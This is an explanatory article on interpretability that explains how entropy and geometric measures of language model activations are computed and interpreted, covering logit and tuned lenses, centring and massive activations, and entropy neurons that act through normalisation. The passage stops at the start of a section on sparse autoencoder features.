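# Entropy and geometry as descriptions of language model activations

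## What is measured: activations as clouds of points

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Between input and output, it represents each word or fragment at each stage of processing as a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. People cannot read these lists directly, so researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how such models arrive at their outputs, often begin by calculating single numbers that summarize how widely the vectors spread, how many dimensions they occupy, or how uncertain the prediction is. Most of these summaries come from information theory and geometry, and several are called "entropy" although they measure different things.

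Calculating these numbers takes little compute, and they often make striking curves when plotted layer by layer. It is much harder to tell when such a number supports a claim about what the model computes and when it only describes the shape of the model's vectors. The answer depends on exactly which vectors were used to calculate the number.

### From tokens to probabilities

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a learned vector for each one. This vector has 1,024 entries in the small model Qwen3-0.6B and 4,096 in LLaMa-7B. A stack of layers then modifies each token's vector, which is called the residual stream. The value of that vector for one token at one layer is an activation.

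Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token it computes weights over that token and the ones before it. The weights sum to one, and the block uses them to average vectors derived from those tokens. Several such weightings run in parallel, and researchers call each one a head. The second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), treats each token on its own: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Both blocks add their output to the activation instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as

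h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

so the activation at any layer equals the initial token vector plus everything the blocks have added up to that point.

Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of these equations to keep the notation simple, but anyone measuring geometry has to include it. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, from ICLR Blogposts, explains that in GPT-2, Llama and most modern designs, a normalisation step comes before every block. A common kind, RMS normalisation, divides the vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries, then usually multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The division preserves the vector's direction but removes information about its original length, so (3, 4) and (3000, 4000) both become (0.85, 1.13) before the multiplication.

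The residual stream keeps the original vector, though, and researchers usually measure the residual stream. A measure can therefore depend heavily on lengths that no block receives. Length does affect the computation in one indirect way, because adding a vector of fixed size changes the direction of a short activation a lot and that of a very long one hardly at all. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a handful of tokens have activations with enormous values in a few coordinates. Normalisation converts these activations into nearly constant vectors that work like fixed parameters for the blocks that follow.

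After the last layer, the model normalises the activation once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the next-token distribution, slightly simplified here, as p = softmax(W · norm(h)), where h is the final activation. A token whose logit is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

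Multiplication by W is linear, so the logits are a sum with one term per block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses this decomposition to find the blocks responsible for a prediction. But the stream as a whole is not linear, and *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why a direction in a middle layer has no fixed effect on the output. If someone adds a vector v at layer 10, every later block receives a changed input and applies its own non-linear functions to it, so the final activation is neither the old one plus v nor the old one plus some simple function of v. Only the last layer has a log-linear relation to the predictions. The architecture alone therefore doesn't justify treating the shape of a middle layer as a fact about the output.

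### Entropy, and the spectrum of a cloud

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its options:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over all options and the result in bits. Suppose a model gives probability 1/4 to each of four tokens. Each term is 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, and the entropy is 2 bits. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first term is about 0.04, the others about 0.07 each, and the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power H turns the entropy back into a count, here 4 options in the first case and 1.18 in the second. *Lapras* (2026) uses this count as the "effective number of candidate tokens" at a step of a model's reasoning. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the entropy can reach 15.6 bits. Some researchers use natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.69 of the resulting unit, the nat) or divide by the maximum, so heights of curves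 from different papers are often not comparable.

The formula works for any list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, whether or not they are probabilities, and the geometric measures rely on this.

If each activation had only two entries, a set of activations would be a cloud of dots on a sheet of paper. Suppose the dots form a long, thin cloud around the origin. For any line through the origin, we can project each dot perpendicularly onto the line and add up the squared distances of the projected points from the origin. The line with the largest sum runs along the length of the cloud. This line is the first principal direction, and its sum is the square of the first singular value, σ₁². The line at right angles to it gives σ₂². By Pythagoras, σ₁² and σ₂² add up to the total squared distance of the dots from the origin. In thousands of dimensions the procedure is the same, with each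 new direction at right angles to all earlier ones.

The list of squared singular values is called the spectrum. Dividing each value by the total gives shares that sum to one, and researchers call the Shannon entropy of these shares the matrix entropy of the cloud. A long, thin cloud has a matrix entropy near zero, and a round cloud in two dimensions has a matrix entropy of one bit.

### Choosing the cloud

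These measures are defined only once we choose which activations belong to the cloud. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses two different clouds. Its "prompt entropy" uses all the tokens of a single prompt, while its "dataset entropy" averages the activations of each prompt into one point and uses the points from many prompts. A third option is to keep only the last token of each prompt, from which the model predicts what comes next. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a cloud of 2,244 last tokens with a cloud of up to 1,024 tokens from one prompt, both from the same layer.

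The first cloud describes variety within a text, and the other two describe how far apart the model places different texts, so there is no reason to expect the same curve from them. The number of points also matters, since a cloud of 20 tokens can span at most 20 directions. Skean and colleagues found that raw prompt entropy in Pythia 410M, a small open model, rises with prompt length.

The next step is centring, which subtracts the cloud's average from every point. For example, the four points (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1) form a small round cloud far from the origin. Their spectrum is 402 and 2, because nearly all their length lies in the direction of their shared offset, and their matrix entropy is 0.05 bits. After centring, the spectrum is 2 and 2 and the entropy is 1 bit. A second cloud, with points (1, 1) and (1, −1), has an entropy of 1 bit before centring and 0 after. Centring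 therefore reverses which cloud has the higher entropy.

Real activations have offsets of this kind. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives figures for GPT-2, based on one average activation per token type. The distance from the origin to the centre of these averages grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. At the last layer, the averages typically lie only 0.3 times that distance from their centre, so the common offset accounts for roughly nine tenths of their total squared length.

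Wang (2026) observed the reversal in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, after damaging Qwen3-0.6B by training it with a learning rate fifteen times too high, in three runs with different random seeds. RankMe, one of several counts of the directions in use, fell in all three runs with centring but rose in two of them without it. Centring can also change only the size of a measured difference. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) compares standard attention with a less resource-intensive design whose heads share some of their parameters. This design appears to lose 12.7 percentage points of diversity between heads without centring, and 3.0 points with it.

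Researchers need to decide whether to include the first token of each sequence, because in many models its activation is far longer than all the others. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used about 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per model to measure how much of the variance of a centred cloud lies along its first principal direction. They then repeated the calculation without the first tokens, and also tried leaving out special tokens, such as the marker that some models place at the beginning of every text.

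| Model | All tokens | Without first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, start marker not added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

In GPT-2, one direction holds almost all the variance because of the first token in each sequence. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction still holds almost all the variance after that token is excluded. The third row shows that a tokeniser setting can determine whether dropping the first token has any effect. Averaging activations over a prompt doesn't remove the first token's influence. If the first of 100 activation vectors is a thousand times longer than each of the others, it contributes at least ten times as much to the average as the other 99 together.

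Rescaling every activation to the same length also limits the influence of the long ones, and it can change the results just as much. In the undamaged Qwen3-0.6B, Wang computed an effective rank, the exponential of a spectral entropy, which counts directions in substantial use. Out of a possible 1,024, it was 1.06 at layer 14 of 28 and 193 at the last layer. After rescaling, it was 309 at layer 14 but still 192 at the last layer, because Wang took the last layer after the model's own final normalisation. The middle of this network is therefore far more compressed than its end when activation lengths count, but noticeably less compressed when they don't.

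Probably no single setting suits every purpose, so a paper needs to state its choices to define its measure fully. Rescaling brings the cloud closer to what the blocks receive. Centring removes a component that all tokens share and that therefore cannot distinguish them, but it also moves the origin, from which normalisation measures direction. The plots in ICLR Blogposts mostly omit the first token, often use unit-length vectors, and skip centring to keep the origin in place. These choices are defensible for looking at directions but poor for studying the large activations themselves.

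### Four quantities with one name

At least four different quantities go by "entropy" in this literature.

| Quantity | What it is the entropy of | One value for each |
|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | the model's probabilities for the next token | token position |
| Attention entropy | the weights one head gives to the current and earlier tokens | token position and head |
| Matrix entropy | the spectrum of a point cloud, scaled to sum to one | point cloud |
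| Entropy of the activations as a random variable | the probability distribution of the activation when the input is drawn at random | layer and source of text |

The first of these can also be computed at intermediate layers. *LLM Microscope* (2025), for instance, takes the entropy over the vocabulary at every token position and every layer. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses the second and third, calling the second the "mixing score" and averaging it over the tokens of a prompt. In the last layers of the models studied in that paper, matrix entropy recovers from a low point, but output entropy is low because the models are most confident there. Entropy can therefore rise or fall at the end of the same model, depending on which measure is used.

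The third and fourth are the easiest to confuse. In a bound on mutual information (how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another), Skean and colleagues interpret the entropy of the activations as the matrix entropy of a dataset. The two can differ widely. If a thousand equally likely points are spaced evenly around a circle, the entropy of the point as a random variable is log₂ 1000, about 10 bits, but the matrix entropy is 1 bit because the circle extends equally in two directions. If the points are then moved onto a straight line through the origin and kept distinct, the matrix entropy drops to zero. The random variable's entropy is still about 10 bits, and each point still identifies its input perfectly, so low matrix entropy does not imply that a layer has discarded information.

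### Probes and ablations

Researchers mainly rely on two further tools to connect a measurement to the computation. One is the probe, a small model trained to predict some property of the text from the activations while the language model stays fixed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations for several question-answering and classification tasks, and found that accuracy peaked between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the network. A good probe shows that the property can be recovered from that layer, but the language model may not use it. For this reason, Barez and colleagues define a feature as having to be causally relevant as well as predictive.

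An ablation tests for causes by removing or overwriting part of the computation and running the rest as usual. In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. The first token's activation then stayed close in length to the others, and the usual fall in matrix entropy did not occur. This is good evidence that the MLP's contribution to the first token causes the fall. Testing whether low entropy serves a purpose in the model requires a different experiment, which changes the geometry and then checks the model's predictions.

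## The entropy of the prediction read out at each layer

A transformer computes probabilities for the next token only after its last layer. To get an output entropy for an earlier layer, researchers apply the model's final steps (normalisation, the unembedding matrix W and softmax) to that layer's activation h and calculate the entropy of the probabilities p that result.

This way of reading out p is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Calculating the entropy at every layer gives an entropy profile, with one number per layer for each token the model predicts. *TriLens* (2026), a method for detecting statements a model has made up, calculates three entropies per layer: one each from the attention block's output, the MLP's output and the activation itself.

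Suppose a toy model has activations with two entries and a vocabulary of four tokens. The rows of W are (2, 0) for "cat", (0, 2) for "dog", (−2, 0) for "tea" and (0, −2) for "milk". Normalisation turns the activation (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13), and multiplying by W gives logits of 1.70, 2.26, −1.70 and −2.26. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.355, 0.626, 0.012 and 0.007, and the entropy is 1.08 bits.

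The logit lens leaves out whatever the later blocks add to h, so p is what the model would predict if those blocks added nothing. The model never runs this way, and training fitted W only to final activations.

### A correction for each layer

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, where nostalgebraist found that the readouts move fairly steadily towards the final prediction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it works much less well on several other models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token is often the one the model has just read.

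The readouts are also systematically biased toward some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's probabilities over many texts in GPT-Neo-2.7B and compared them with the average of the model's real predictions. The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical, was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. It is only 0.007 bits between the average predictions of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B.

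Two things can go wrong. Later blocks may add roughly the same vector to every activation, which the logit lens omits, and different layers may use different directions for the same information. The tuned lens tries to correct both problems with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A · h + b)

Training adjusts A and b to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final distribution, while the model stays fixed. Belrose and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the bias and predicted the next token better than the logit lens. They also checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they erased one direction at a time from the activations and ran the remaining layers. The directions with the largest effect on the lens's prediction also tended to have the largest effect on the model's, with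 a rank correlation of 0.89.

The correction can change the entropy a lot. If the later blocks of the toy model add (2, −4) on average and b equals that vector, adding b to the activation (3, 4) before the readout gives (5, 0). The probability of "cat" rises from 0.355 to 0.89, and the entropy falls from 1.08 to 0.62 bits, although the model and its activation are the same.

### What entropy profiles can distinguish

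In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Irwin and colleagues (2025) used logit-lens profiles to compare models with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. They found that models of the same family have similar profiles when depth is plotted as a fraction of the network. In GPT models, the entropy starts high and falls gradually. In Gemma models, it starts low, rises in the middle layers and falls again just before the end. Llama models resemble Gemma models but have a steeper rise and a longer plateau.

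Ali and colleagues tested how distinctive the profiles are with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each profile the most common label among the labelled profiles most similar to it. The classifier identified the model family with an F1 score of 98 out of 100, where F1 penalises both missed and false identifications.

Ali and colleagues next kept the model fixed and varied the task. They asked six models to continue a short story, count its words, or name its subject or main idea. They used 800 prompts per task, with two wordings of each instruction, and put the instruction before or after the story. In a third of the prompts, they shuffled the story's words. The classifier distinguished the tasks with an AUC of 94.8 to 98.4, depending on the model. An AUC of 50 is chance, and 100 means the classifier always ranks a profile of the right class above one of another class. Profiles also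 separated poems, scientific pieces and chat logs on the same set of topics, with an AUC of about 98 in both models tested.

Ali and colleagues repeated the task experiment in Gemma-2-2B using only some of the layers. In this repeat the model sampled its words according to their probabilities, which may be why the result for the full profile is lower than in the main experiment.

| Layers in the profile | AUC for task type |
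|---|---|
| First only | 68.3 |
| Middle only | 78.8 |
| Last only | 76.8 |
| First, middle and last | 86.1 |
| All | 90.5 |

The intermediate layers therefore add information that the last layer's entropy doesn't contain. But the last layer's entropy alone, where the readout is the model's real prediction, gets more than halfway from chance to the full result. This is unsurprising, since a word count and a story continuation are very different texts to predict.

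Ali and colleagues interpret the entropy profiles as decision strategies. In their terms, a layer that raises the entropy expands the set of candidate tokens, and one that lowers it prunes the set. They suggest that larger models in a family refine the same decision process that smaller ones use.

They tested the importance of the two strategies by skipping layers while six models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For each question, they skipped the layers with the largest rises in entropy, the layers with the largest falls, or random layers. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. Skipping the layers with the largest rises also did more damage than skipping those with the largest falls in three of the four Gemma models, but the reverse was true in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B.

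This experiment shows that some of the skipped layers are essential. It is weaker evidence that they are essential for expanding a set of candidates, since skipping a layer removes everything it contributes. Their depth could also explain the result. In Llama the steep rise in entropy comes before a long plateau, so the layer with the largest rise is probably an early one, and every later layer depends on what it adds. Random skipping doesn't control for this because it draws from all depths. A better control would skip other layers that are at about the same depth but leave the entropy unchanged.

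### What the entropy leaves out

Entropy depends on the list of probabilities but not on which tokens they belong to. In the toy model, the activation (−3, −4) gives "milk" a probability of 0.626, "tea" 0.355, "cat" 0.012 and "dog" 0.007. This reverses the ranking that (3, 4) produced, but the entropy is still 1.08 bits. If one layer had the activation (3, 4) and the next had (−3, −4), the entropy profile would be flat between them even though the most likely token changed from "dog" to "milk".

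Entropy can also rise without an increase in the number of serious candidates. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 at one layer, for an entropy of 1 bit. At the next layer, one token has a probability of 0.9 and a hundred others share the rest equally. The entropy is now 1.13 bits, so this counts as expansion, even though the number of tokens with a probability of at least 1% has fallen from two to one. Ali and colleagues compare changes in entropy with changes in the candidate count, layer by layer, for an example prompt, but the relation between the two depends on what counts as a candidate.

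Normalisation can also make the entropy rise and fall. If the toy model's activations had a third entry that W ignores, the entropy would be 0.98 bits for the activation (3, 4, 0) and 1.99 bits for (3, 4, 100), close to the maximum of 2. The large entry increases the length by which normalisation divides, so the other entries shrink and the logits move closer together. If one layer wrote this entry and a later layer removed it, the profile would show expansion followed by pruning, even though the ranking of the four tokens stayed the same.

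Belrose and colleagues point out that real activations often contain a few entries with very high variance, unevenly distributed across layers. Some neurons near the end of the network also change the output entropy in a similar way. How much these features contribute to the profiles in *Entropy-Lens* is unknown, but removing the largest entries before the readout could test this.

### How the readout shapes the early layers

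Ali and colleagues say they don't know which parts of a model or its training give each family its characteristic profile. One candidate is weight tying, which uses one matrix for both the input vectors and the unembedding. If an activation in a tied model has hardly changed since the input, its highest logit will often belong to the input token, because the dot product of a vector with itself tends to be large. The readout can then have low entropy because it favors the current token, before the model has done much to predict the next one.

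*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists both GPT-2 and Gemma as tied models. Tying therefore can't explain the family profiles by itself, because Gemma's profiles start low and those of GPT models start high. Tying is used largely to save parameters, but it also affects early readouts. Lopardo and colleagues trained tuned lenses on tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. At the input layer, the KL divergence between the readout and the final prediction was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The training data also differed somewhat, so tying may not account for the whole gap, and the comparison measures divergence rather than entropy.

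The choice of lens matters even more. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens on four models, including Pythia-6.9B. At Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. With the logit lens, most of the top-ranked tokens at early layers were outside the thousand most common.

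Gupta and colleagues trust the tuned lens and conclude from it that models begin with guesses based on word frequency and refine them later, since roughly 60 to 80% of the top-ranked tokens in early layers are no longer top-ranked at the final layer. To check whether the lens's training had created the pattern, they trained another lens with the word "the" weighted a thousand times less. "The" was still the second most frequent prediction in early layers.

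*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different interpretation. They found that in roughly the first third of Anthropic's Claude models, the tuned lens's matrix A does almost nothing. When they removed the vector b, the tuned lens gave nearly the same readouts as the logit lens. Almost all of the tuned lens's advantage at these depths therefore comes from b, which is the same for every input.

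If the same is true of Pythia, the frequent words come from the lens. A lens that can't extract anything useful from an activation gets closest to the final predictions by always producing their average, and frequent words dominate that average. The experiment with "the" doesn't rule this out, because a constant that favours other common words could also favour "the" if their rows in W are similar. Under both explanations, early activations contain little that a linear correction can turn into a good prediction, but the explanations differ on whether the model is guessing. In the extreme case where the lens's prediction depends only on b, the early part of a tuned-lens entropy profile measures how unevenly words are distributed in the training text.

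### Whether the model uses the intermediate predictions

No block in the network receives the probabilities that a lens calculates. The classifier that recognises tasks from entropy profiles therefore has the same limit as any probe. It shows that the profiles contain information about the task, but not that the later layers use the intermediate predictions.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, notes that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. Barez and colleagues likewise say the decoded tokens show at most what information someone could recover from the activation. An activation in a middle layer can also contain a lot of information when the entropy is high, since probes often classify texts best from those layers.

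The best evidence that readouts can track the computation comes from an experiment by Gupta and colleagues. They took the activation from which a model was about to answer a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D after a swap in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a swap in later layers.

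The tuned lens predicted where this change would happen, based on the first layer where the valid options filled the top ranks. The prediction was accurate for three of the four models but too late for Llama3-8B, where invalid options such as "neutral" stayed near the top. This is good evidence that the tuned lens reflects something real about the later layers, at least for questions with fixed answers. But the method requires knowing which tokens rank highest, and an entropy profile discards that information.

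Gurnee and colleagues ran a harder test, of whether a lens reveals the intermediate steps of a computation. They compared the two older lenses with their own Jacobian lens, which replaces A with the average effect that a small change in the activation has on the model's final activations, estimated from a thousand texts. One of their prompts requires the model to work out the unstated word "Mars" before answering "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network and never ranked "Mars" first. The logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" until about 58% of the way through, then showed "Mars" and "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

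They then measured how often each lens recovered a known intermediate concept in six sets of prompts. The Jacobian lens did best on all six, and the tuned lens generally did worst. They invented the Jacobian lens and chose tasks with hidden intermediate steps, but they also supported the comparison with interventions. On the prompts with several reasoning steps, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing either other lens's direction for it.

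The order is nearly reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens predicts it best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens predicts it worst through most of the network. A low tuned-lens entropy in a middle layer can therefore mean that the answer is already predictable from the activation while the model is still computing an intermediate step. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which training a correction makes decoding more accurate but gives a less faithful picture of when the model has finished computing.

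Entropy profiles are also less closely linked to uncertainty than we would expect if they traced a decision process. Ali and colleagues used the profiles to distinguish right from wrong MMLU answers and reached an AUC of 67 to 74, which is better than chance but far below the results for task type. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) compared right and wrong answers in five models on 11 multiple-choice datasets, using the tuned lens to follow the probability of the model's final answer. This probability jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, and was somewhat lower after the jump for wrong answers.

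Kim and colleagues also recorded the layer after which the top answer no longer changed. Wrong answers settled slightly later in almost all combinations of model and dataset, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3. The two papers' findings are compatible. A wrong answer usually comes with somewhat lower confidence, which a classifier can detect in an entropy profile, but the model doesn't appear to reach it through a clearly different sequence of steps.

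In the last few layers of the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, all three lenses converge on the model's next-token prediction, so an entropy profile is most trustworthy in these layers. In earlier layers, supporting a claim about what the model is deciding requires examining the tokens as well as their entropy, and intervening to change the candidate tokens while leaving the rest of the activation alone.

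## Neurons that raise or lower the output entropy

In the toy model of the previous section, a large entry that the unembedding matrix W multiplies by zero raised the entropy, because normalisation shrank the other entries. Real models contain neurons with this effect. A neuron is one entry of the vector inside an MLP, after the non-linear function. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which the MLP multiplies by the neuron's current value and adds to the residual stream.

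*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens in the last layer. If a neuron's output vector points in a direction that W maps almost to zero, a high value of the neuron makes the final activation longer but barely changes the components that determine the logits. Normalisation then divides by the new length, which shrinks those components. All logits therefore shrink by the same factor and move closer together.

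For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and an entropy of 0.83 nats. Halving the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, which raises the entropy to 1.02 nats but keeps the ranking the same. To halve the logits, the neuron has to double the activation's length. The vector it adds is at right angles to the original activation, so it must be about 1.7 times as long. Halving the logits has the same effect as raising the temperature, a constant that divides all logits, to make a model's text more varied.

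### The effective null space of the unembedding

The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it maps to zero. In GPT-2 Small, W maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits, so every input direction could affect the logits. We can check whether they all do with the singular value decomposition, which gives 768 perpendicular directions and a singular value for each. The singular value is the length of the output when the input is a vector of length 1 in that direction.

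Stolfo and colleagues found that the singular values drop sharply to almost zero near the 755th. They call the space spanned by the last few directions, 12 in this model, the effective null space. These singular values come from a weight matrix rather than a cloud of activations, so they don't depend on a choice of texts or tokens.

The ratio ρ measures how much of a neuron's output vector lies in the null space. It is the length of the vector's projection onto the null space, divided by the vector's full length. For example, if the vector has a component of length 4 inside the null space and one of length 3 outside it, its full length is 5 and ρ is 0.8.

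It isn't clear why training leaves these directions almost unused. Dropout may be one reason, because it randomly sets entries to zero during training and so favors storing information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was largest among the ten or so smallest. This result is consistent with the dropout explanation, but it comes from only one pair of small models.

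### Finding the neurons

The name "entropy neurons" comes from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They studied neurons with large weights, which training penalises. One of these was in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, and its effect varied less across the logits than that of any other neuron in the model. When they fixed its value at increasingly high levels, the output entropy rose strongly while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed.

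A neuron one layer earlier has almost the opposite output vector, and raising its value lowered the entropy. It can do this by cancelling part of the activation's existing component in the null space, which shortens the activation. The same cancellation might explain why raising the entropy neuron occasionally lowered the entropy, which Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues noticed but did not explain. They also warned that fixing a neuron at an artificial value doesn't show what it does in ordinary text.

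Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with a long output vector and an even effect on the logits. To measure evenness, they computed the cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and each token's row of W, then took the variance over the vocabulary. A low variance means that the neuron moves all logits by a similar amount, and adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Six neurons stood out, and all six write almost exclusively into the effective null space.

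### Freezing and removing the normalisation

If these neurons work through normalisation, they should lose most of their effect when the normalisation is held fixed. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues ablated a neuron by replacing its value with its average, and measured how much the loss (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token) changed. They then repeated the ablation with the normalisation held fixed, so that it divided by the same number as before.

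They ran both versions on 25,600 tokens of web text. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing made no significant difference. For the six entropy neurons, freezing removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. They estimate that about 80% of the neurons' effect depends on the normalisation in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where most of the effect must come from direct changes to the logits.

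Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism more drastically in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They gradually replaced the normalisation's variable division in GPT-2 models with division by a fixed number, fine-tuning the models to adapt. Ablating any of the top three entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

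The neurons' effect was also much weaker in a control model that received the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation, so fine-tuning accounts for part of the change. However, the effect did not disappear in the control.

The model without normalisation was also overconfident. Its average output entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. Its calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think that losing the entropy neurons is only part of the reason. The model's loss on web text was only 0.025 higher than the control's, so a model can apparently predict almost as well on average without this mechanism.

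The evidence that entropy neurons work through normalisation is unusually strong for a geometric finding. The weights determine the null space, and a neuron that writes there can affect the output only through the normalisation. Two different interventions on the normalisation had the predicted result. Freezing one divisor removed most of the effect on entropy, which would not be expected if ρ were merely correlated with that effect.

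### What the neurons do in ordinary and repeated text

Spreading out the probabilities raises the loss slightly when the model is right and lowers it a lot when the model is confidently wrong. For example, halving the logits 2, 1 and 0 raises the loss from 0.41 to 0.68 if the first token is correct, but lowers it from 2.41 to 1.68 if the third token is correct.

Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern for neuron 2378, one of the strongest in GPT-2 Small. When they capped its value at its average, tokens that the model had predicted well became slightly more probable, while the loss on some badly predicted tokens rose sharply. In one text about skin treatments, the model confidently but wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes". The neuron fired at "Mes" and kept the loss lower than it would otherwise have been. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B has a similar effect.

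Stolfo and colleagues studied repeated text in more detail, because models become very confident when they can copy. They wrote each 100-token passage twice in a row. During the second copy, the loss and entropy fell sharply, and the average values of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. When they held neuron 2378 down to its average from the first copy, the entropy fell by up to another 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more confident. Ablating two of the other neurons slightly raised the entropy, so not every entropy neuron increases it.

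A 100-token passage repeated word for word is an extreme case. In natural text with repeated six-token phrases, Stolfo and colleagues found that ablating neuron 2378 reduced the entropy by up to 20%. Neuron 2870 raises the entropy only at the beginning of a repetition, when there is less evidence that the repetition will continue. For instance, if a text has mentioned "Mr. Smith", a later "Mr." may introduce someone else.

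### Token frequency neurons

Without information about the context, a model's best prediction is to give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training text. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M's output tends to be closer to these frequencies when its entropy is high. They also found neurons in the last layer that move the output towards or away from these frequencies.

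These token frequency neurons act on the logits directly. They mainly add a multiple of a fixed list, which contains each token's log frequency minus the average log frequency. Suppose this list is −1, 0 and 1 for the three tokens in the example, so the token with the highest logit is the rarest. Adding half of the list to the logits 2, 1 and 0 gives 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02 nats. If the token with the highest logit is the most common instead, the list is 1, 0 and −1. Adding half of it gives 2.5, 1 and −0.5, and the entropy falls to 0.62 nats.

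Adding the same list can therefore raise or lower the entropy, depending on the context. It can also change the ranking. In the first case, adding 1.5 times the list gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which reverses the order of the tokens.

Stolfo and colleagues identified these neurons by ablating each neuron twice, as in the normalisation experiment. The second time, they held fixed the part of the logits that lies along the frequency list. This removed much of the effect of the five neurons they selected.

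One of them, neuron 417, moves the output closer to the token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This is possible because, on average, the model predicts common tokens more often than they occur. The neuron tends to raise the entropy on tokens that the model predicts correctly. In repeated passages, however, Stolfo and colleagues found that ablating it raised the entropy, so there it makes the model more confident. Describing such a neuron simply as one that raises or lowers entropy would be misleading.

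### Dense features and attention sinks

Traces of the null space also appear in sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or feature, should ideally be used rarely and have a recognisable meaning. But some features are dense, meaning active on more than 10% of tokens, and researchers have suspected that these are artefacts of training.

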